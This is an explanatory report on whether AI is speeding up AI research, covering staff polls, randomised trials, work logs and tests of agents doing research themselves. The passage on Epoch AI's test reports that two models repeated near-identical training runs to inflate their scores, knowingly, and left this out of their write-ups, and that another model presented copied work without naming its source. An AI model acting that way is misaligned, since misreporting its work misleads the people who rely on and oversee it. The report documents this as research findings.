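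The definition doesn't specify a cause, so an enormous purchase of chips could satisfy it. Respondents thought this unlikely and expected any rapid acceleration to come mainly from post-training. The pace must also average three times the old pace over two years, so a company that ran at twice the old pace in the first year would need to run at four times the old pace in the second.

The survey describes the baseline in more than one way. In its introduction, a tripling means that each year brings as much progress as the three years up to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If AI progressed faster in those three years than between 2018 and 2024, this standard is harder to meet than the one in the question respondents answered.

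The median expert gave a tripling a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Both groups also gave estimates on the assumption that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. Their medians were then 20.5 and 18 percent, which suggests that the superforecasters' doubts were largely about whether AI could do such work. The experts surveyed thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These medians are only a rough record of opinion in 2025, because the survey had 18 respondents and some appear to have understood the definitions differently.

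Progress has since been faster than many specialists expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic does not answer the survey question, because it uses a different baseline and covers one company. Even against METR's baseline, Anthropic would have to average four times the old pace from October 2026 to October 2027 for the two-year average to reach three times.

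The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, also includes a tripling. It tracks the "AI R&D progress multiplier" of a fictional company called OpenBrain, which compares the company's research progress with what it would achieve in the same time without AI. The multiplier reaches three in January 2027 with a model called Agent-2. OpenBrain does not release the model, and only the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies know its full abilities.

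In the scenario, the multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. A multiplier of three therefore doubles the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2), so Anthropic's doubling is closer to this stage of the scenario than it first appears. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised overall progress to 1.8 times its earlier rate, which requires a multiplier of about 2.6. In October 2026, Anthropic would thus have been most of the way to the scenario's January 2027 stage, and Mowshowitz judges that events are several months ahead of the scenario. Events have also been less secret than in the scenario, since METR published its estimate a week after its work at the company ended.

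## Why does more output not mean equally faster progress?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, yet METR found that the company's overall pace had only about doubled by October. Building a better model also requires inputs other than code, and those did not grow eightfold.

### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and 50 of them went on work that agents can now do. Even if the agents finish their part instantly, the other 50 days remain, so the project goes at most twice as fast. More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of the original work by a factor s, that part now takes p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore goes this many times as fast:

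1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | AI part 3 times as fast | AI part 10 times as fast | AI part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

To triple the speed of development, the whole project has to take a third of its original time. Work that AI doesn't speed up can then account for at most a third of that original time, so AI has to take over at least two-thirds, even if it works instantly. If AI does its part ten times as fast, that part has to make up 74 percent of the original time. At five times as fast, it has to make up 83 percent, and at three times as fast, AI would have to speed up everything.

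Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites its own code-review bottleneck as an example.

Most of the possible gain in speed is in work that people and Claude do together, the middle of the scale in Anthropic's automation index, but the index does not measure how fast that work goes. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026. If that share had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the whole would have gone 1.35 times as fast. If the roughly two-thirds that Claude did under close direction had also gone twice as fast, the whole would have gone 2.4 times as fast. These calculations treat the index as a share of the original working time, which may not be accurate.

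The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same and that people finish one task before they start the next. If tasks overlap, faster agents may save less. An engineer who writes analysis code during a week-long training run will not get the result any sooner by writing the code in an hour. Agents can also create new tasks. If checking their output adds 10 days to the 100-day project, instant agents make it 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

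The share p also has to refer to the work as it was before AI. If AI triples a project's speed by doing 74 percent of the original work ten times as fast, that work now takes up only 22 percent of the project's time. Someone who timed the tasks today and put 22 percent into the formula would get a speed-up of only 1.25.

### What changes when people reallocate their time

When some tasks become quicker, people usually change how much of each task they do. A researcher who used to think for days about which of ten designs to test might now have agents build all ten. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) works out that if people divide their time sensibly, the overall gain is at least what the bottleneck formula gives and at most s, the speed-up of the AI part.

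The result between these limits depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, the two kinds are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one, people keep spending the same share of their time on each. Above one, they shift time towards whatever has become faster. If AI makes half of the original work ten times as fast, Cunningham's formula gives an overall gain of 1.8 at an elasticity of zero, 3.2 at one and 5.5 at two. Speeding up half the work could therefore be enough for a threefold overall gain, if people can usefully spend the saved time on more of the work that AI does well.

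But the same flexibility makes time savings misleading. Cunningham, an economist at METR, imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would once have taken him eight hours. Measured by time saved, he now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. Yet he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so the real gain is much smaller than a doubling. He guesses that most of what language models do for him is like this.

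### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

In July 2026, Kwa used this theory to estimate the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from the company's code figure. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median answer when he asked people for a reasonable figure. He also assumed that AI helped only with coding, that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one, and that staff divided their time to get the most research done. At an elasticity of one, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

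The elasticity is unknown, but it has little effect on Kwa's estimate, which starts from the amount of code people actually produced. That amount already reflects how they chose to spend their time. If we knew only that coding had become eight times as fast per hour, the uplift could be 1.8 at an elasticity of zero or 4.5 at two. Suppose instead that we know output rose eightfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, people spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so coding must have become 23 times as fast. It then takes only 17 percent of their time, and the hours it frees bring the uplift to 2.75. If the elasticity is three, people spend 95 percent of their time coding and need to be only 4.2 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 3.07.

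An elasticity of zero, which would mean that code is only useful in fixed proportion to other work, is impossible under his assumptions. Even if coding were instant, people could at most double the other work, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. The uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, and he settled on about 2.5.

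Kwa's colleagues and readers mostly disputed his assumption about the value of a line of code. AI tends to write more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the increase, because AI was already writing the majority of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was only 2.5 times its old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times that old level in one quarter and eight times in the next.

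Much of the new code may also be worth little. People at METR now use AI to do things they would never have coded by hand, such as building a web page to watch their agents or redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. One colleague argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold. By Kwa's square-root rule, the uplift would then be about 1.6. A reader pointed out that a lot of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as its coding agent, which win customers without improving the next model. Another reader, who builds software with agents, said that his team could test many more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

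The disagreement depends on whether Anthropic's staff spend their time well. Kwa assumes they do and concludes that the extra code must be valuable. Someone who doubts that code can replace other research work would conclude from the same numbers that people are writing too much of it, perhaps because it is fun or because managers can see it. Anthropic could settle part of this by measuring how much wordier AI code is than human code. One reader suggested having an AI delete every unnecessary line from large samples of both.

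Some of Kwa's assumptions make his figure too low. If AI also made the non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Given the objections and this correction, an uplift between 1.5 and 3 seems a fair reading of the eightfold figure for spring 2026.

Even the top of that range would not come close to tripling the pace of research. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace scales with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and tripling the pace would take an uplift of 7.4.

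### Can researchers replace chips?

Rules of this kind treat compute as a separate input because experiments need chips. Good researchers can use fewer chips by designing better experiments and dropping weak ideas early. How far this can go again depends on how well one input can substitute for another, in this case research labour for compute.

Suppose labour and compute matter equally, and a company starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of research. With an elasticity of one,

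research = √(labour × compute)

If compute stays constant, labour must rise ninefold for research to triple. Cotra's estimates use this rule. It covers only software progress, so tripling overall progress in those estimates took a 25-fold increase in labour.

With an elasticity of one half,

research = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

Nine times the labour now gives 1.8 units of research, a hundred times gives 1.98, and no amount of labour gives more than two. The arithmetic is the same as for a project in which AI can speed up only half the work. More chips would raise the limit. Nine times the labour with 1.8 times the compute would triple research.

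| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed to triple research with fixed compute | Most that unlimited labour can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times | no limit |
| 1 | 9 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 12 times | about 30 times |
| 0.5 | impossible | 2 times |

The third row matches a case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's work. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. A tripling is possible under that limit but not under a twofold limit, even though the two elasticities are close.

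Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and employees from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should buy far more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. Compute did become much cheaper, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute and employees good substitutes.

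However, models also grew enormously over that decade, so an experiment on a nearly full-sized model needed far more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts how many such experiments a company could afford. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying for them. This version put the elasticity at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

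Neither estimate is very reliable. The study had 27 observations, one per company per year. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went into research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate is also unstable. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

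The field's history is a reason to doubt that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is very low. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by perhaps eight orders of magnitude and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strict complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long ago. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, because their number grew much more slowly than compute.

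How much faster progress becomes depends mostly on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also expect abundant AI labour to make experiments more informative, for instance by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping the run as soon as the answer is clear. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. If this holds generally, agents could produce many small improvements while the important ones were still limited by the supply of chips.

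More historical data of the same kind will probably not settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate relies on weaker data than most people realise. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of compute and labour and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

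### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Doubling the number of researchers may not double the speed of progress, because some of them may make the same discovery, and the second copy adds almost nothing. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and describe it with a parameter λ, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Doubling research effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2 to the power λ. If λ were 0.7, twice the effort would make progress only 1.6 times as fast, and tripling the speed would take 4.8 times the effort. In the example with equal weights and an elasticity of one, labour would then have to rise 23-fold instead of ninefold.

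Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks even this is too generous, because a fixed λ means that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times, and each round depends on the one before. Training runs are limited in the same way, because many of their calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but each run takes as long as before.

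Coordination also limits progress. A million agents are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But agents can share code and experiment logs instantly, and a new copy needs no training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once, after which further gains would depend on better tools for dividing the work.

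Research also gets harder over time. Bloom and colleagues found that in industry after industry, research effort kept rising while each researcher achieved less, because people had already made the easier discoveries. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up while each improvement takes more work, as long as the capacity to do the work grows faster. A company therefore has to keep adding capacity to maintain a faster pace, as Cotra also noted.

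### Can software progress feed on itself?

AI might supply that growing capacity itself, through recursive self-improvement. Eth and Davidson ask whether this could overcome the growing difficulty of research once AI can do all of it, even if the company bought no more chips.

Their answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. If r is 0.7, each doubling of capability takes 2.69 times as much work as the one before. The AI researchers have also become twice as capable, so the doubling takes 2.69 / 2, or 1.35, times as long. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 0.63 times as long as the last, so after a doubling that took one month, the next three would take 19, 12 and 8 days.

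In past data, r was about 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for one kind of logic solver. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements that efficiency data don't capture. In their view, perhaps the most important objection is that all this progress took place while compute was growing fast. More chips allowed more experiments, and each new scale made new easy discoveries possible. Assuming a fixed stock of chips, they lowered r to between 0.5 and 2 and put the probability of a self-accelerating loop at 30 to 60 percent.

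Training time also slows progress, because each generation has to wait for the next model to finish training. Shorter runs would help. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 percent as long as the last, any number of generations would fit into 20 months. Trammell's more basic objection is that estimates of r above one come from a period when research teams grew at an ordinary pace, so they do not show that a company could make use of an exploding number of AI researchers at once.

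A threefold speed-up in AI progress requires much less than a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes that after full automation, AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and possibly more than ten times. Its simulations hold compute constant, and software supplied only half of earlier progress, so achieving three years of overall progress in one year would take six years' worth of software progress. These estimates assume AI that can replace every researcher, which no company had in 2026.

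Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop was already strong enough with the AI of 2026. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities keep speeding up without more people or chips. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- the return to research, meaning how fast methods improve relative to the growth of research effort
- the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point on Epoch AI's capability index
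- the response of capabilities to better methods.

They set the return to research at 1, because methods became about three times as efficient each year while people and chips also roughly tripled. They set the response of capabilities at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and index scores. The remaining quantity, the gain in research productivity from each extra index point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

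To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to 9 percent growth per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a ninefold uplift over the same 16 points. The authors think even fourfold is very likely too high, so the loop appears to have been well below the threshold.

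The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs, though. One estimate listed in the paper is that methods improve tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 percent, below the authors' 9 percent. Other evidence pushes the threshold up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and if research effort is growing that much faster, each unit of it achieves less. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the authors believe the value of an extra point has been rising. In an accompanying note, METR describes the calibration as very loose and says the evidence cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

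Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could fade. If training depends on two components and AI is good at improving only one, progress surges while that component is the main constraint, then slows once the other accounts for most of the cost. Some components also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already uses half of their theoretical capacity, agents can at most double its efficiency. They expect the largest boosts in work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures. A company could therefore triple its pace for a few months through such improvements and then lose most of the gain, even though its agents were producing as much as ever.

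## Can surveys, trials and research tests show a speed-up?

The calculations in the last section need an estimate of uplift, and the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used came from asking Anthropic's staff. Uplift is hard to observe directly because nobody can watch the same researcher do the same month's work with and without AI. Researchers have instead tried asking people to estimate it, timing people as they work, and giving models whole research projects to see how far they get alone.

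### What staff say

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work they took on because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

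The answers rose quickly over the year. In February, the median answer from Anthropic's researchers was two for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a rise from two to four that quickly amounts to about sixteenfold growth per year, though he doubts that either figure is right in absolute terms. The October Slack polls averaged around 12 for the best internal model, which according to The Indian Express was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

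Even an accurate answer to such a poll would not measure the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everyone really worked four times as fast, AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast. The author doesn't believe the fourfold figure. His best guess, held with low confidence, is a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would also put it closer to 1.5 than to four.

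Outside the AI companies, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, academics, researchers and founders. It asked about the value of their work in three ways. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves their team would have to hire to replace them if the copies had no AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. When METR asked how many times longer the tasks would have taken without AI, the median was three. Depending on the question, the same workers could therefore appear to be three times as productive with AI or only 1.4 times.

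### Why the answers run high

Some of the gap between speed and value arises because people take on jobs that only AI makes worth doing, like Cunningham's literature reviews. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been counting all the time saved on such jobs. The wording of the March poll helps correct for this when people would otherwise have skipped a whole project, but not when they add extra charts, tests and tools to a project they would have done anyway.

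People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. In the METR trial described below, experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR's own staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, or overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

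METR looked closely at the seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and doubted most of their claims. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. It was suspicious of another two because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew about agents. Only one person's agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this was more a gain in quantity than in value.

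Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI were probably more likely to reply. Todd suspects that Anthropic's polls overrepresent the heaviest users. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers to the October polls low-effort and pointed out that an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

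Staff surveys can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the survey was poorly framed, had too few respondents and offered answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

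Employees' survey answers can also miss some of AI's contribution. If agents carry out a project that no employee directs, it won't appear in anyone's estimate of their own productivity. This mattered little while people used AI mainly as an assistant, but it would matter a lot at a company whose agents did most of the work.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be more detached. It would also like to replace hypothetical trade-offs with real ones. For example, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That answer might be more informative if METR then took the tools away from some respondents. Actual usage is harder to exaggerate than survey answers. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in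 October 2026, up 62 percent in a month. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, and heavy use can be wasteful.

The polls are probably most useful for showing change over time. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, comparing polls cancels out the exaggeration, and the rise from two to 12 is a real sixfold increase within a year. That is a big assumption, because the polls differed in their wording and respondents. Also, as agents improve, people may spend more time on work they would once have skipped, which would make the exaggeration grow along with the real gain.

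### Timing people at work

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on speed, so no one has to guess it. Developers list the tasks they intend to do, and researchers randomly choose the ones on which AI is allowed. With enough tasks, the two groups should be similar in every other way, so a difference in average time is due to AI.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, most of them an hour or two long. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, an error of about 40 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Experts in economics and machine learning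 had also expected AI to help. The slowdown is now of historical interest, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, though nobody knows whether people misjudge newer tools by the same amount.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results the following February. For the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new recruits the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. An 18 percent reduction makes a task 1.2 times as fast, and a 38 percent reduction makes it 1.6 times as fast. For a threefold speed-up, AI would have to cut the time per task by 67 percent.

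METR nevertheless considers these figures an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours.

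For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to eight hours each and the other two to one hour each. With AI, all ten would take 66 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. If the developer submits only the eight tasks that AI helps with least, the trial will measure a speed-up of only 1.25 times. As AI improves, this selection of tasks hides more of its effect.

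Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its raw results showed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but does not put a number on the gain.

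One possible fix is to assign each participant to use AI for all tasks or none, rather than deciding task by task. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR has also considered shorter trials with higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

### What work logs can add

Coding agents record what they do, so researchers can study their effect without asking anyone to work by hand. For METR (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated, from a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

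The results ranged from about 1.5 for one member of staff to about 13 for another. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. People use agents for jobs that agents do well. They also know their own work better than the imagined engineer does, so they would have needed less time to do it by hand. In one person's sample of eight code changes, work that would never have happened without AI made up about 47 percent of the estimated time. The language model's estimates were also too high in most of the 34 cases that Deng could compare with human ones. When she asked several staff to estimate the time saved, all of them gave lower figures than those from the logs, even though self-reports run high compared with trials.

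Time spent on other work during the day reduces the gain further. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5-fold gain.

The logs also show that the person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A conventional trial, in which developers finish one task before starting the next, misses any benefit from doing several at once. The transcripts can't show whether the extra tasks were worth doing.

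An AI company could apply the same method to thousands of its own staff every month. This would show whether agents were saving more time than before on the work people gave them. However, people choose what to delegate, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's task success rates.

### Giving models the research itself

Surveys, trials and logs all concern people who use AI. If models could do research alone, a company's progress would depend much less on how productive its staff were. Tests of this ability have given seemingly contradictory results.

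The most impressive result came from Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, which tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The scale ran from the weak supervisor's performance on its own to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 and the well-trained strong model scores 80, a supervision method that brings the strong model to 70 has closed half the gap.

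Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97 percent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour. If the researchers worked normal weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, so the experiment doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work was better than an hour of a person's. The comparison is still relevant to how fast research could go, because a company can buy agent hours far more easily than it can hire researchers. However, people set the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

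*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, by Epoch AI, of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the model had never seen. The human method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

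Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after equal training time, the figure was 15 percent. Sol seems to have developed its method by adapting others it already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score, and their own reasoning shows they knew this would make their results look better than they were. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. Anyone who relied on such work would have to check it closely, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

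Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so they no longer had to come up with the idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO that it presented without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore struggled not only to come up with the idea but also to make it work once they had it.

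*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research that has no single score. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus GPU time. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

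The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did badly mainly because of poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had started with, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time writing a paper arguing that no good solution existed. AI reviewers repeatedly found the drafts inadequate, often for the same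 reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their usage budget left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and found many of the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or a badly designed set-up caused them.

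### Why the results differ

| Test | What the agents had to do | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raise a score on a problem people had chosen | Two researchers working for about a week | 97% of the gap closed, against 23% |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method that beats a strong existing one | A successful method from a recent paper | 15% of its gain for one model, no gain for the other |
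| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question and write it up | A paper good enough for a top conference | Both papers rejected |

Agents do best when they can try something, get a score, and try again many times. In an extreme case of this, another of Anthropic's tests gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and the new model has to make that code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these results don't represent a speed-up of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was.

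But a clear score is not enough, since the agents did badly on Epoch AI's test, which also had one. Each attempt required a training run whose outcome varied by chance, so the agents couldn't try thousands of small changes and keep whatever worked. The starting point was also strong. In the conference projects, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they failed most clearly at this.

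The standard of comparison matters at least as much. A week's work by two people is a much lower standard than a method that succeeded well enough to become a paper. Most human research projects don't produce anything as successful as SDPO, and a typical researcher with 3,000 hours of GPU time might also have achieved little. Epoch AI's result therefore shows that the models could not reproduce one of the field's successes on demand, but it doesn't show that they were worse than an average researcher.

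The models also differed. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their experiment because, they said, Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5's failure in Epoch AI's test may therefore be weak evidence about the versions that Anthropic's own researchers use.

METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research report no human result, or only what people achieved in eight or 40 hours, and that the tasks are often unlike the work at leading companies. A good score can also overstate how useful the output is. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

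### Could any of this establish a tripling?

If the October polls were right and Anthropic's researchers were 12 times as productive, Cotra's rule implies that software progress would be about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. A more generous calculation, which uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and assumes that software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, gives about 2.9 for overall progress. So even the highest average that staff have reported would not quite produce a tripling unless compute also grew faster. If the true uplift was half as large, the same two calculations give 1.7 and 2.1. METR's estimate of about two for Anthropic falls in that range, but the halving is only a guess, so the match only weakly supports either figure.

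Surveys are better suited to flagging a possible speed-up than to establishing whether one has happened. If managers in careful surveys began to report a 25-fold gain in value, a threefold speed-up would be plausible enough to justify examining the models themselves.

A good trial could do more to rule out a tripling caused by AI. If a company randomly assigned whole teams to work with or without its best agents, and the teams with agents achieved only 1.5 times as much, AI could not be tripling the company's overall pace under either calculation. A large difference would be less conclusive, because once the trial ended, all the teams with agents would be competing for the same chips. METR's existing trials can't rule out a tripling, since they covered open-source developers using 2025 tools. A company running a new trial would have to give up a lot of research work. OpenAI's staff valued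 their agents at 40 percent of their team's headcount, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to take agents away from half its researchers for months.

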